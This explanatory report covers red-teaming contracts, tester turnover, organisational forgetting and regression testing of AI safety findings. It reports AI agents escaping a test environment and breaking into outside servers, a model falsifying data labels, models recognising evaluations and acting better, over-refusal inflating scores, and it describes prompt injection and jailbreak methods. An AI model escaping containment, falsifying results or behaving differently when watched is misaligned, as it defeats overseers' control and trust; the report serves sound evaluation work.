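The broadest clause covers confidential information, which includes what OpenAI tells the tester, the terms of the contract and the tester's own "work product". OpenAI did not publish a definition of work product, but the term presumably covers findings, transcripts and anything else the tester makes for the job. The tester must keep all of this secret and may not use it for any purpose "other than to perform Services for OpenAI".

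These last words stop a tester from using a finding for another client. If a firm discovers that editing a manual gets dangerous chemistry out of one company's model, it would naturally try the same thing on a competitor's. Under this clause it can't use its notes from the first job to do that, even though the second company would badly want to know.

The same wording appears to let the firm reuse its notes on OpenAI's next model if OpenAI hires it again. The combination of confidentiality and short-term contracts causes the loss, because testers can use what they learned for only one customer, and that customer may never hire them again.

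A second clause covers research and publication. Testers either keep the right to use their work for research and teaching or get that right through a licence from OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work under some of the contracts. The use must be non-commercial, so a paid test for another developer would not qualify. Testers also need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, but OpenAI lists three reports that came out after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and one on GPT-5 by Irregular, a security firm.

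The publication clause makes a model's outputs confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the time the tester wants to publish. The final model stops being "non-public" on launch day, but outside testers do much of their work on early checkpoints, which may stay non-public forever because OpenAI has no reason to release them.

There are exceptions for information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show they already had, or that they properly receive from someone else. The exception for what a tester already had matters most to an evaluator like METR, which brings its own tests and can presumably keep them. It is less clear that testers can keep a script they write during an engagement. The two "Supplier" clauses also lack a "residuals" provision, which some technology contracts include to let people keep using what they remember unaided. The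 chemist's confidential finding is hard to separate from her general skill, so a cautious tester might avoid the whole subject.

The third clause is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may also publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without asking permission, so they could repeat an attack after launch. But this clause probably comes from a different agreement, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that the two-year limit applies to a hired "Supplier".

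Two years is a long time at the pace of recent releases. A tester who learned something confidential about o1-preview in September 2024 would have been free to use it in September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, after GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI could arguably treat a jailbreak as a trade secret, since much of its value depends on few people knowing it, and the tester might then have to wait longer.

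In 2023, OpenAI told individual experts in its Red Teaming Network that they could still publish their own research and take other work, but that their red teaming might remain confidential "for an indefinite period".

Other large developers do not seem to have published comparable terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's are strict or ordinary. But Amazon's arrangement with Chatterbox Labs shows that a testing firm can withhold its prompts from the developer.

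A former tester could try an old attack on a new model as an ordinary customer, but this may break the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Researchers feared that a company might suspend their accounts or sue them. A post with the same title on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site adds that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. These policies may have changed since 2024.

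### The case for secrecy

A reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model is dangerous, especially while the model is in use and the developer has no fix. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is why companies encourage or require red teamers to keep vulnerabilities inside the organisation. A testing firm that kept every successful attack on its clients' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

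Developers also have good reason to worry about contractors leaking their commercial secrets. Mercor is a start-up that supplies contractors to AI companies for work on training data. In spring 2026 hackers broke into its systems through a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed how the leading developers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

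The best argument for non-disclosure agreements may be that testers learn more when they sign one. OpenAI says it uses them so it can share non-public information. A developer probably wouldn't show a model that lacks safeguards to someone who was free to describe it in public.

These are mainly arguments against disclosure, but OpenAI's clause also restricts use. A tester could keep a jailbreak from the public and still try it for a second client who had signed a similar agreement. If the attack worked, however, the tester would have to include it in the second client's report, and the second client could then try it on the first client's model. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a common rule for sharing such findings with each other. Without one, the first client's caution is understandable, though that client also benefits commercially from keeping a test it paid for away from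 a competitor.

### What researchers know about the testers

Testers take their tacit knowledge with them when they leave, so it matters how long they stay in the field. Research on their working conditions is mostly about mental health, and none of the four works in this section measures how often red teamers leave or what their employers lose when they do.

The closest study is by Zhang and colleagues, who in the summer of 2023 surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. They later tested their recommendations in workshops with 14 people. Participants tended to see the work as a temporary, replaceable, entry-level job. One said the only way to grow was to "get a new skill set and then leave this role". Zhang and colleagues recommend clear career paths to keep experts from leaving.

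However, their sample does not represent short-term testers well. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red teaming. Of everyone surveyed, 78% were full-time employees, and nearly all the rest were full-time contractors. More than half had been in their roles for at least two years, which suggests that many stayed longer than the gloomier quotations imply.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful material, the worse they could feel about themselves. If this drives the most skilled testers out first, more knowledge would be lost than a count of departures suggests. This is only a possibility, because the study did not follow people over time.

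Testers had less experience in the Chinese study. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had been red teaming for under a year, and nobody had more than four years' experience. One team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. A woman at an e-commerce company said a senior colleague had told her that looking at AI-generated pornography was affecting his life, and had then resigned before she arrived.

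This is limited evidence. The interviews averaged 46 minutes, Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' contacts, and only two participants worked for outside red-teaming companies. Generative AI was also new enough that most people in a growing field would have been beginners even if nobody had left.

The other two works make arguments without samples of their own. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe companies moving red teaming from their own employees to outside vendors, often overseas. They worry that handing out work in small pieces to people around the world makes the workers harder to trace and protect. Expertise probably becomes harder to trace too. A developer that buys 10,000 prompts from a vendor may not know which three people wrote the good ones, and so could not ask for those people again.

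Pendse and colleagues draw on Zhang and colleagues and on research about actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. They argue that project contracts and non-disclosure agreements make it risky for red teamers to talk about their working conditions or organise to improve them. They accept that hiring by project brings in a wider range of people, who may find failures that a fixed team would miss.

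One proposal is a professional body that works across companies, modelled partly on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It could bargain over working conditions and hold conferences where testers share methods, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. The proposal is mainly meant to improve testers' welfare, but the body might also preserve some general knowledge when individual contracts end. Testers would still be unable to share specific findings.

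### Contractors dismissed between projects

News reports from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly intermediary firms can break up a workforce, though most of the people involved were not red teamers. Scale AI, which supplies training data and also tests models, laid off about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the company had apparently been losing customers since Meta's investment the month before. Some months after the investment, Scale also cut a dozen contractors from its Red Team by email, according to Telecomlive's *‘Your assignment is terminated’*, which credits Business Insider.

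The Red Team cut is the most relevant of these cases, but too little is public to tell what knowledge was lost. Scale may have kept thorough records, or the twelve people may have been the only ones who understood a client's model. There is also no public information on whether Scale hired replacements.

In November 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a data-labelling project that employed about 5,000 people at its peak. One contractor complained in Futurism's *Short Changed* that the company had kept saying the project would continue until the end of the year. Mercor then offered the workers similar jobs on another project at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Offering workers similar jobs is one way to keep their experience, but a 24% pay cut gives them less reason to accept.

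After the breach at Mercor the next spring, contractors on its Meta projects could not log hours while the work was on hold, according to WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026). An experienced red teamer in that position would have to look for other work and might not be available when the project resumed.

### When the developer's own staff leave

OpenAI's contract terms leave most of the written knowledge with OpenAI, so continuity depends heavily on the people there who read the reports. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research on responsible AI work in which reorganisations disrupted institutional memory and broke up important working relationships. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'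 process*). The team's members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, but an outside tester returning for a second engagement might no longer know whom to ask about the first.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

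The public statements don't establish who is right, but METR lost a contact who knew the case. The three researchers also said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely about safety. If so, OpenAI's remaining staff may tell outside evaluators less than the contracts allow, and the next evaluator will have more to rediscover.

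## How fast do organisations forget when teams break up?

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly an AI developer or a testing firm loses what its red teamers learn. The closest measurements come from shipyards, aircraft plants and similar workplaces, and they vary widely. Estimates for the same kind of ship range from a shipyard losing nearly all its knowledge within a year of stopping work to possibly losing none.

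Researchers call the loss organisational forgetting, though it can happen without anybody's memory failing. A shipyard that lays off its experienced welders and later hires beginners becomes worse at welding, even though the welders it laid off still know how to do it.

### The standard model

In many industries each unit takes less labour as the organisation makes more of them. The traditional learning curve counts all past output equally, so a ship launched ten years ago adds as much experience as one launched last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers give older experience less weight:

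K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge in month t, and q(t) is the experience it adds that month, which researchers usually measure by counting units produced. λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's stock that the organisation keeps. If λ is 1, it keeps everything, and the equation gives the traditional curve.

If an organisation with 100 units of knowledge stops work entirely, at λ = 0.75 it has 75 units after one month, 42 after three months and 3 after a year. At λ = 0.95 it has 95, 86 and 54 units at the same points.

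Suppose that a team tests models for one month in every four and gains 10 units of experience each time. After several rounds, it would begin each engagement with about 5 units at λ = 0.75 and about 44 at λ = 0.95. The developer would lose little by replacing the team in the first case, but would lose more than four engagements' worth of experience in the second.

Researchers can't observe K directly, so they estimate λ by fitting it to changes in labour costs over time. Anything else that raises costs after a slow period can therefore look like forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* that large estimates of forgetting may be spurious for this reason.

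### Shipyards and aircraft

The best-known estimate comes from the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut that quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, puts the loss at about 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of its knowledge.

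The shipyard records turned out to be a poor measure of learning, because a yard can also build faster by adding machinery or lowering its standards. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, showed that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose as the yard added equipment and as the quality of its ships fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew.

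Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from National Archives records and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. Thompson found much slower forgetting than the earlier study had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo, as quoted by kingcnut, puts Thompson's figure at 3% to 6% a month.

Benkard had better data for this question. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, at a rate of 4 to 42 a year, and recorded the labour used on each one. The hours per plane fell to about a sixth of their original level by the 112th plane and then rose again. The traditional learning curve cannot explain a rise, and Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that a 1977 strike did not explain it either. Allowing for forgetting explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the traditional curve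 could not. The best estimate of λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, was 0.96.

On Benkard's figures, a plant that stood idle for a year would need about 36% more labour for its next plane than before the break. If λ had been 0.75, it would have needed nearly nine times as much as before the break.

| Source of the estimate | Workplace | Share kept each month | Share left after a year without work |
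|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Wartime shipyards | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Thompson | Wartime shipyards | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | Aircraft plant | 96% | 61% |

Lockheed's union contract probably made the loss worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs when they opened, and in a layoff they could take the jobs of junior colleagues. One vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs, and some of them then needed retraining. Some of the lost experience presumably belonged to people who still worked at Lockheed but in different jobs.

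Staff turnover may partly explain why some workplaces forget faster than others. Park (2023), in *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, reviews this research and notes that knowledge fades faster where turnover is high. Turnover is high in fast food, where Darr, Argote and Epple studied pizza franchises, and low in farming on Israeli kibbutzim. Benkard also reports that the franchises kept less of their experience each month than Lockheed did.

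All of these workplaces are very different from AI safety testing. An architectural engineering firm is closer, because it sells skilled work by the project. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers seven years of projects at one such firm and reports "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". This is encouraging for specialist testing firms, which can keep their staff and files between clients. It is much weaker evidence about experts a developer brings together to test one model, who disband when the work ends.

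### Losing people and losing practice

An organisation can forget because people leave or because the people who stay fall out of practice. David and Brachet, whose work Park reviews, found that departures caused about twice as much forgetting. If the same were true of AI testing, a developer would gain more from rehiring its previous testers than from shortening the gap between engagements. That is a reasonable starting guess, but one study from another field can't establish it.

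Time away still matters for difficult work. Ramdas and colleagues, also in Park's review, studied surgeons who used various devices in hip replacements. With two kinds of device that were hard to use, operations took longer the more days had passed since the surgeon last used one. In a laboratory experiment, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, people returned to a task after up to 114 days, and how much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. METR's 95-day gap between OpenAI models in 2025 falls within that range, though its staff could practise on other models.

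Drexler and Schoar found that loan officers' departures did less harm when they were expected, provided that the person leaving had both the time and an incentive to pass on what they knew. With a short testing contract, everyone knows the end date from the first day, but testers have little incentive to share their knowledge. None of the contract terms that OpenAI has published includes payment for briefing the next tester, and a tester who hopes to win the next contract has a reason to withhold useful knowledge.

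Organisations can also depend less on individuals by building what they know into tools and routines. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting reduced the gains. According to Park's summary, knowledge built into technology lasted longest, and knowledge that only individuals held faded fastest. Studies of factories that added a second shift support this. Most workers on the new shifts were new to the company, but they matched the first shift's productivity very quickly because they inherited its tools and routines.

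METR's suite of software tasks is a tool of this kind, and a new employee could run it without having met its designers. But a tool preserves only what somebody thought to build into it. The severity of an event also seems to affect how long organisations remember it. Madsen found that American coal mines retained the lessons of major accidents for longer than those of minor ones. If red teaming works the same way, a developer will forget near misses sooner than a jailbreak that delayed a launch.

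### Skilled people who move between employers

Research on heart surgeons suggests that testers cannot take all their skill to the next client, which makes short contracts more wasteful. Park cites Huckman and Pisano's study of surgeons who worked at several hospitals to support the point that what contractors learn elsewhere may not work in a new organisation until they combine it with local knowledge. Local knowledge includes which colleague has treated similar patients and who is willing to help. An outside red teamer has to learn similar things, such as which engineer can explain why a filter blocked a harmless request.

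Teams also learn things together that their members can't take with them individually. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, cites Huckman, Staats and Upton's work on software development as evidence that experience as a team speeds up learning. People who have worked together know who is best at which job and have learned to trust one another. A developer that rehires five former testers but puts them in five different teams would therefore lose some of what they had learned together.

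There is also evidence in favour of temporary workers. Park studied how 40 hospitals in New York State responded to a new medical guideline in 2006, which recommended treating mild cases of stable coronary artery disease with medicine instead of a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. In data on 85,567 patients, the hospitals that adopted the advice fastest had a moderate share of doctors working as contractors. Hospitals with very few or very many contractors were slower.

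Park's explanation is that contractors brought experience from other hospitals, employees knew how to get things done in their own, and the two groups got on best when neither was too large. If this is right, a developer should want some outsiders on every team. But confidentiality clauses like OpenAI's would reduce this benefit. The hospitals were also learning to apply a public guideline, which is a different problem from remembering an unpublished attack.

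Lapré reports that Wiersma compared 27 regions of the Royal Dutch Mail and found that those with more temporary employees learned faster. Postal work may be easier to learn than red teaming, but the result is evidence against a general rule that temporary staff make an organisation forget.

### Why finished projects teach so little

A developer can keep every report and still fail to learn from them. The most useful evidence comes from a factory that made tire cord, the reinforcing material inside tires. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 62 quality-improvement projects the factory ran over a decade. Lapré and others then sorted the projects by whether the people running them had worked out why a problem occurred and whether they had tested a solution in production.

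Projects that produced a theory and properly tested a solution sped up the reduction in waste, while those that produced a theory without properly testing a solution slowed it down. Experts from the company's central research department had often proposed these untested theories, which were not ready for a full-scale factory. The remaining projects had no clear effect.

The company then tried to copy its most successful production line at other plants, with disappointing results. The copies lacked management support and people with the right mix of knowledge to solve problems that crossed departments. Written instructions evidently weren't enough, even within one company making similar products.

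Many organisations never form a theory of what causes their problems. Tucker and colleagues watched nurses deal with 120 problems, and in 92% of cases the nurses worked around the immediate problem without looking into its causes. They were busy, they took pride in coping alone, and some may have been reluctant to take up a doctor's time. None of this was unreasonable, but the same problem could return on the next shift.

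A developer under pressure to release a model has similar reasons to train it to refuse one harmful prompt and move on. A future tester would learn more from an explanation of why the attack worked than from the prompt alone, especially with evidence that the explanation held up in new tests. Developing and testing an explanation takes time that a tester with three working days is unlikely to have.

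### How far the comparison with red teaming holds

Successful attacks on an AI model vary more than Liberty ships did, and finding a jailbreak again adds little once the developer has fixed it. Running an existing set of tests is still repetitive enough for the forgetting model to make sense. For open-ended red teaming, it isn't clear what q(t) should measure, since hours, prompts and successful attacks would all give different results.

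The results are also hard to measure. If a returning team breaks the new model less often than it broke the old one, the testers may have forgotten things or the safeguards may have improved. Thompson faced a similar problem with Calship, where ships per worker rose while quality fell.

Variety may help testers learn. Lapré describes an experiment by Schilling and colleagues in which people learned faster when they did related tasks than when they repeated one task or did unrelated ones. Successive models from one developer look like related tasks, but researchers would still need to measure directly whether red teamers improve with practice.

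It is also unclear how much of a red teamer's skill is specific to one developer. Lockheed built two main versions of the TriStar in the same plants, and Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience with one carried over to the other. The figure would be lower for a completely different aircraft. Language models from different companies may have more in common than different aircraft do, since testers attack nearly all of them by writing text.

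If the skill is mostly general, a freelance tester who leaves one developer and spends eight months attacking a competitor's models will still be in good practice when they return. The first developer has lost some knowledge specific to its own models, but the field has lost very little. An estimate of λ based on one developer's results would miss the work its former testers did elsewhere.

The hardest objection to answer is that a new model makes old knowledge obsolete anyway, so there is little point in preserving it. Benkard's work shows that this effect is real and easy to confuse with forgetting. The first TriStar of the new version took about 25% more labour than another plane of the old version would have. When Benkard left the change of version out of the calculation, the estimate of λ fell from 0.960 to 0.952, because some of the extra labour for the new design was then counted as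 forgetting.

The value of keeping a team therefore depends on both how fast testers lose knowledge and how much of it still applies to the next model. Suppose that 70% still applies, as at Lockheed, and that 95 days pass between engagements. At λ = 0.96, testers could still use 62% of their old knowledge, and perfect memory would raise that only to 70%. At λ = 0.75, they could use 29%, so preventing the loss would more than double what they could use. The 70% figure comes from aircraft, and the true figure for AI models could be much lower after a major change in safeguards.

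Developers may also misjudge which knowledge is obsolete. Park cites the case of Steinway, which decided to bring back a discontinued piano and found it had no records or blueprints for building it. A jailbreak that fails on this year's AI model can also seem worthless, but it might work on the next one.

Researchers could separate forgetting from obsolescence by asking former testers to attack an old checkpoint again before they try the new model. The old checkpoint would not have changed, so doing worse on it would suggest that the testers had forgotten something. Developers would have to keep old models available to outsiders, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

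## Can past findings be turned into tests for the next model?

The most obvious way to keep a finding after the person who made it has left is to turn it into a test that anybody can run. Programmers have done this for decades. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. A programmer fixes the code and adds a short test that enters the name O'Brien. This test then runs automatically, along with all the others, whenever somebody changes the program. If the crash returns three years later, the test fails within minutes, even if everyone who remembered the bug has left.

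This method suits ordinary software. The same input normally gives the same output, so one run is usually enough. Most changes affect a small part of the code, so the programmer knows where to look when a test fails. The programmer can also find out why the crash happened, and a proper fix will work for other names with an apostrophe, such as D'Angelo, as well as for O'Brien.

Language models are harder to test this way. A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. Retraining changes a huge number of internal values at once, so adjusting a model's tone can also change what it refuses. Developers often can't explain exactly why a jailbreak worked. They can train the model on examples of refusing it, but the model may learn to refuse only that wording and similar ones.

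In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that a defence called RPO was a narrow fix of this kind. RPO adds protective text to the model's instructions, and its designers had tuned that text against existing and automatically generated jailbreaks. New attacks got past it up to 98% of the time.

### From a red teamer's prompt to an automatic test

In the DALL-E 3 test that Ahmad and colleagues describe, GPT-4 used the red teamers' prompts as "seeds", writing variants of them and later grading the results. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that the company assesses the quality of red teamers' data before reusing it. Staff must also decide what the model should have done, because a prompt with no right answer can't serve as a test.

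Testing variants of a past attack can expose a fix that covers only the original wording, if the variants differ in ways that matter. OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. It had begun rewarding an attacker model for trying attacks unlike its earlier ones.

Someone who knew why the original attack worked could say which details to vary. The chemist in the invented case earlier, for example, would have varied the editing task rather than the length of the conversation.

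The test was limited in what it could catch because GPT-4 graded only the text of each image request, before DALL-E 3 generated anything. The "visual synonyms" that had once got past a DALL-E system's defences might well have passed this check too.

Other findings are easier to grade. Red teamers working on GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI wanted the model to use only its preset voices, so it built a test that detects when the model uses any other voice. It also used the red teamers' data, which covered many voices and accents, to test the model's abilities and refusals with different speakers. Even data that hadn't revealed a failure was useful after the campaign.

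The final step is to run the test again on later models. Ahmad and colleagues call these evaluations "repeatable", but they don't mention how many times OpenAI gives a model each prompt. Some of OpenAI's newer tests count repeated attempts. In one jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets a set number of tries, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

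A good test based on past findings also includes harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on both kinds of request. The model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99%.

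### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a model fails a test with probability p on each run. The chance that it passes one run is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent runs all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of failure on each run | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 100 runs | Missed by 300 runs | Missed by 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
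| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a retest of 100 runs will miss it more than a third of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it is gone. To bring the chance of a miss down to 5%, a tester needs about 3/p runs, where p is the failure rate, which is about 300 runs in this case.

Apollo Research's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how easily this could happen. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times on Astra, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

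The formula also needs a separate p for each finding, because an average can hide large differences. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) measured agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had a 57% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts at each would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have had a much lower chance.

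Grader mistakes make the test less reliable. If a grader overlooks one failure in five, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.8%, and the chance that 300 runs catch no failures rises from 5% to 9%. False alarms may cause more trouble. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will raise about three false alarms in 300 runs, roughly as many as there are real failures, and someone has to read every flagged answer.

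Showing that a failure has become more common takes many more runs. A tester needs about 2,300 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level.

These numbers are a strong reason to use automatic tests. A computer can put a short prompt to a model 300 times in minutes. A red teamer whose attack takes an hour of conversation could not repeat it 300 times in a ten-day contract. A manual retest that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a rare failure is gone.

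### A safety score that fell in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports two clear falls in safety scores. OpenAI gave the model difficult requests based on real conversations and measured the share of its answers that stayed within policy. For gore, the share was 70.3%, down from 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model in the series. For sexual content, it fell from 85.7% to 80.6%.

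OpenAI noticed the drops because it ran the same benchmark on both models and compared the results prompt by prompt. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If nothing has changed, each model should have passed about half of these prompts. A split too uneven to be explained by chance suggests a real change.

The test did not flag every large drop. The score for hate fell more than the score for sexual content, from 90.4% to 82.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI may have had fewer prompts about hate.

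Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. The score for sexual content involving minors was 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, then 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0% for the next three models. OpenAI did not mark the latest drop as significant. A test of the whole decline since GPT-5.1 Instant might have found it significant, but the card doesn't include one.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant anyway, relying on an additional safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users and on further protections against gore and sexual content for users it believed were under 18. Many software teams would have blocked the change until the tests passed again. That rule would be hard to apply to a language model, because retraining it to fix one score could lower another. Without such a rule, though, a failed test is only one factor in the decision to release.

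In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi describes another fall on an OpenAI test. Resistance to prompt injection dropped from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, about 18 times as many failures. Thezvi argues that 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test. That is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of security, but near-perfect scores are normal in regression testing, where software teams expect almost all their old tests to pass and keep running them to catch the rare failure.

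By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had "saturated" them, scoring so high that the tests could no longer measure progress. If it has also stopped running them privately, it has lost a simple way to detect the return of an old weakness. A developer can keep running a saturated test with little effort and doesn't have to include it in the system card.

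Less rigid tests can reveal regressions too. Using an automated behavioural audit, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5. In particular, it was somewhat more likely to accept users' claims of authorisation without proof.

### Shared collections of attacks

A test that only one developer holds depends on that developer's staff to maintain it. Shared collections of tests can remain available after the tester's contract has ended and the developer has lost interest in a particular problem.

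AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich, tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents in simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and Slack channels. CAISI's staff spent several days improving it for their January 2025 tests. They repaired bugs in its scenarios and added more serious tasks, such as stealing a user's files. They then published the extended version, and the government's data catalogue entry for NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* gives February 2025 as the date of its last modification. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

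AgentDojo's software is still easy to use. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page in the British institute's open library of tests, a tester can install it and run it on a chosen model with a few commands. But Nasr and colleagues found that its original attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two simple defences that newer attacks defeated more than 95% of the time. A new tester can therefore reuse the software, but would be unwise to rely on the attacks that come with it.

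Gray Swan, a red-teaming firm, refreshes its collection of attacks by holding public contests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its contests in early 2026. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The people who invented these attacks may never have worked for OpenAI, and OpenAI could use what those people had learned without finding them again.

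CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one of Gray Swan's contests. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against each model. CAISI is to receive data from the contest, including the participants' strategies, so a government body will also keep some of what they learned.

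The contest also produced evidence on which attacks are worth keeping. Some worked on many models and in many situations. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer with a well-defended model would therefore gain little from a collection of attacks on weaker models, including its own older ones if they were much easier to break. Other developers would gain most from attacks on the most robust model, but that model's developer has good reason to keep those attacks secret.

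If a collection of attacks is public, anyone can use it to check a new model, but attackers can use it too and developers can train on it. A firm like Gray Swan can restrict access, but everyone else then depends on the firm to stay in business and choose the attacks well.

### How a stored test loses its value

Training on known attacks is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes a good score on those attacks less informative. The developer can no longer tell from that score whether the model has learned to resist a type of attack or only the examples it has seen.

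OpenAI tried to address this when it tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. On the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a combined score that high, Astra must have done well on the unfamiliar half too. The comparison with Sol is less fair because OpenAI chose the prompts to be hard for its earlier models.

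Test results can be misleading when a model already knows the material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. In one case it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different historical flaw and used that. OpenAI built a new version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra developed full attacks on that version 31.5% of the time. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so memory might not explain the whole difference. Knowing the material makes a model look more dangerous on ExploitBench, which measures ability, but would make it look safer on a jailbreak test.

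Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would, a problem that stopped Apollo from giving a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, developers can treat the results much like those from a test the model saw in training.

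Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise as tests by using real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the last reply. Another system then labelled the replies. This is also a regression test, because it compares how two models behave at the same point in a conversation. But real conversations contain few sophisticated attacks, so this method can't replace a collection of red-team findings.

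OpenAI later used a similar method on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Replaying real tasks evidently doesn't hide the test completely.

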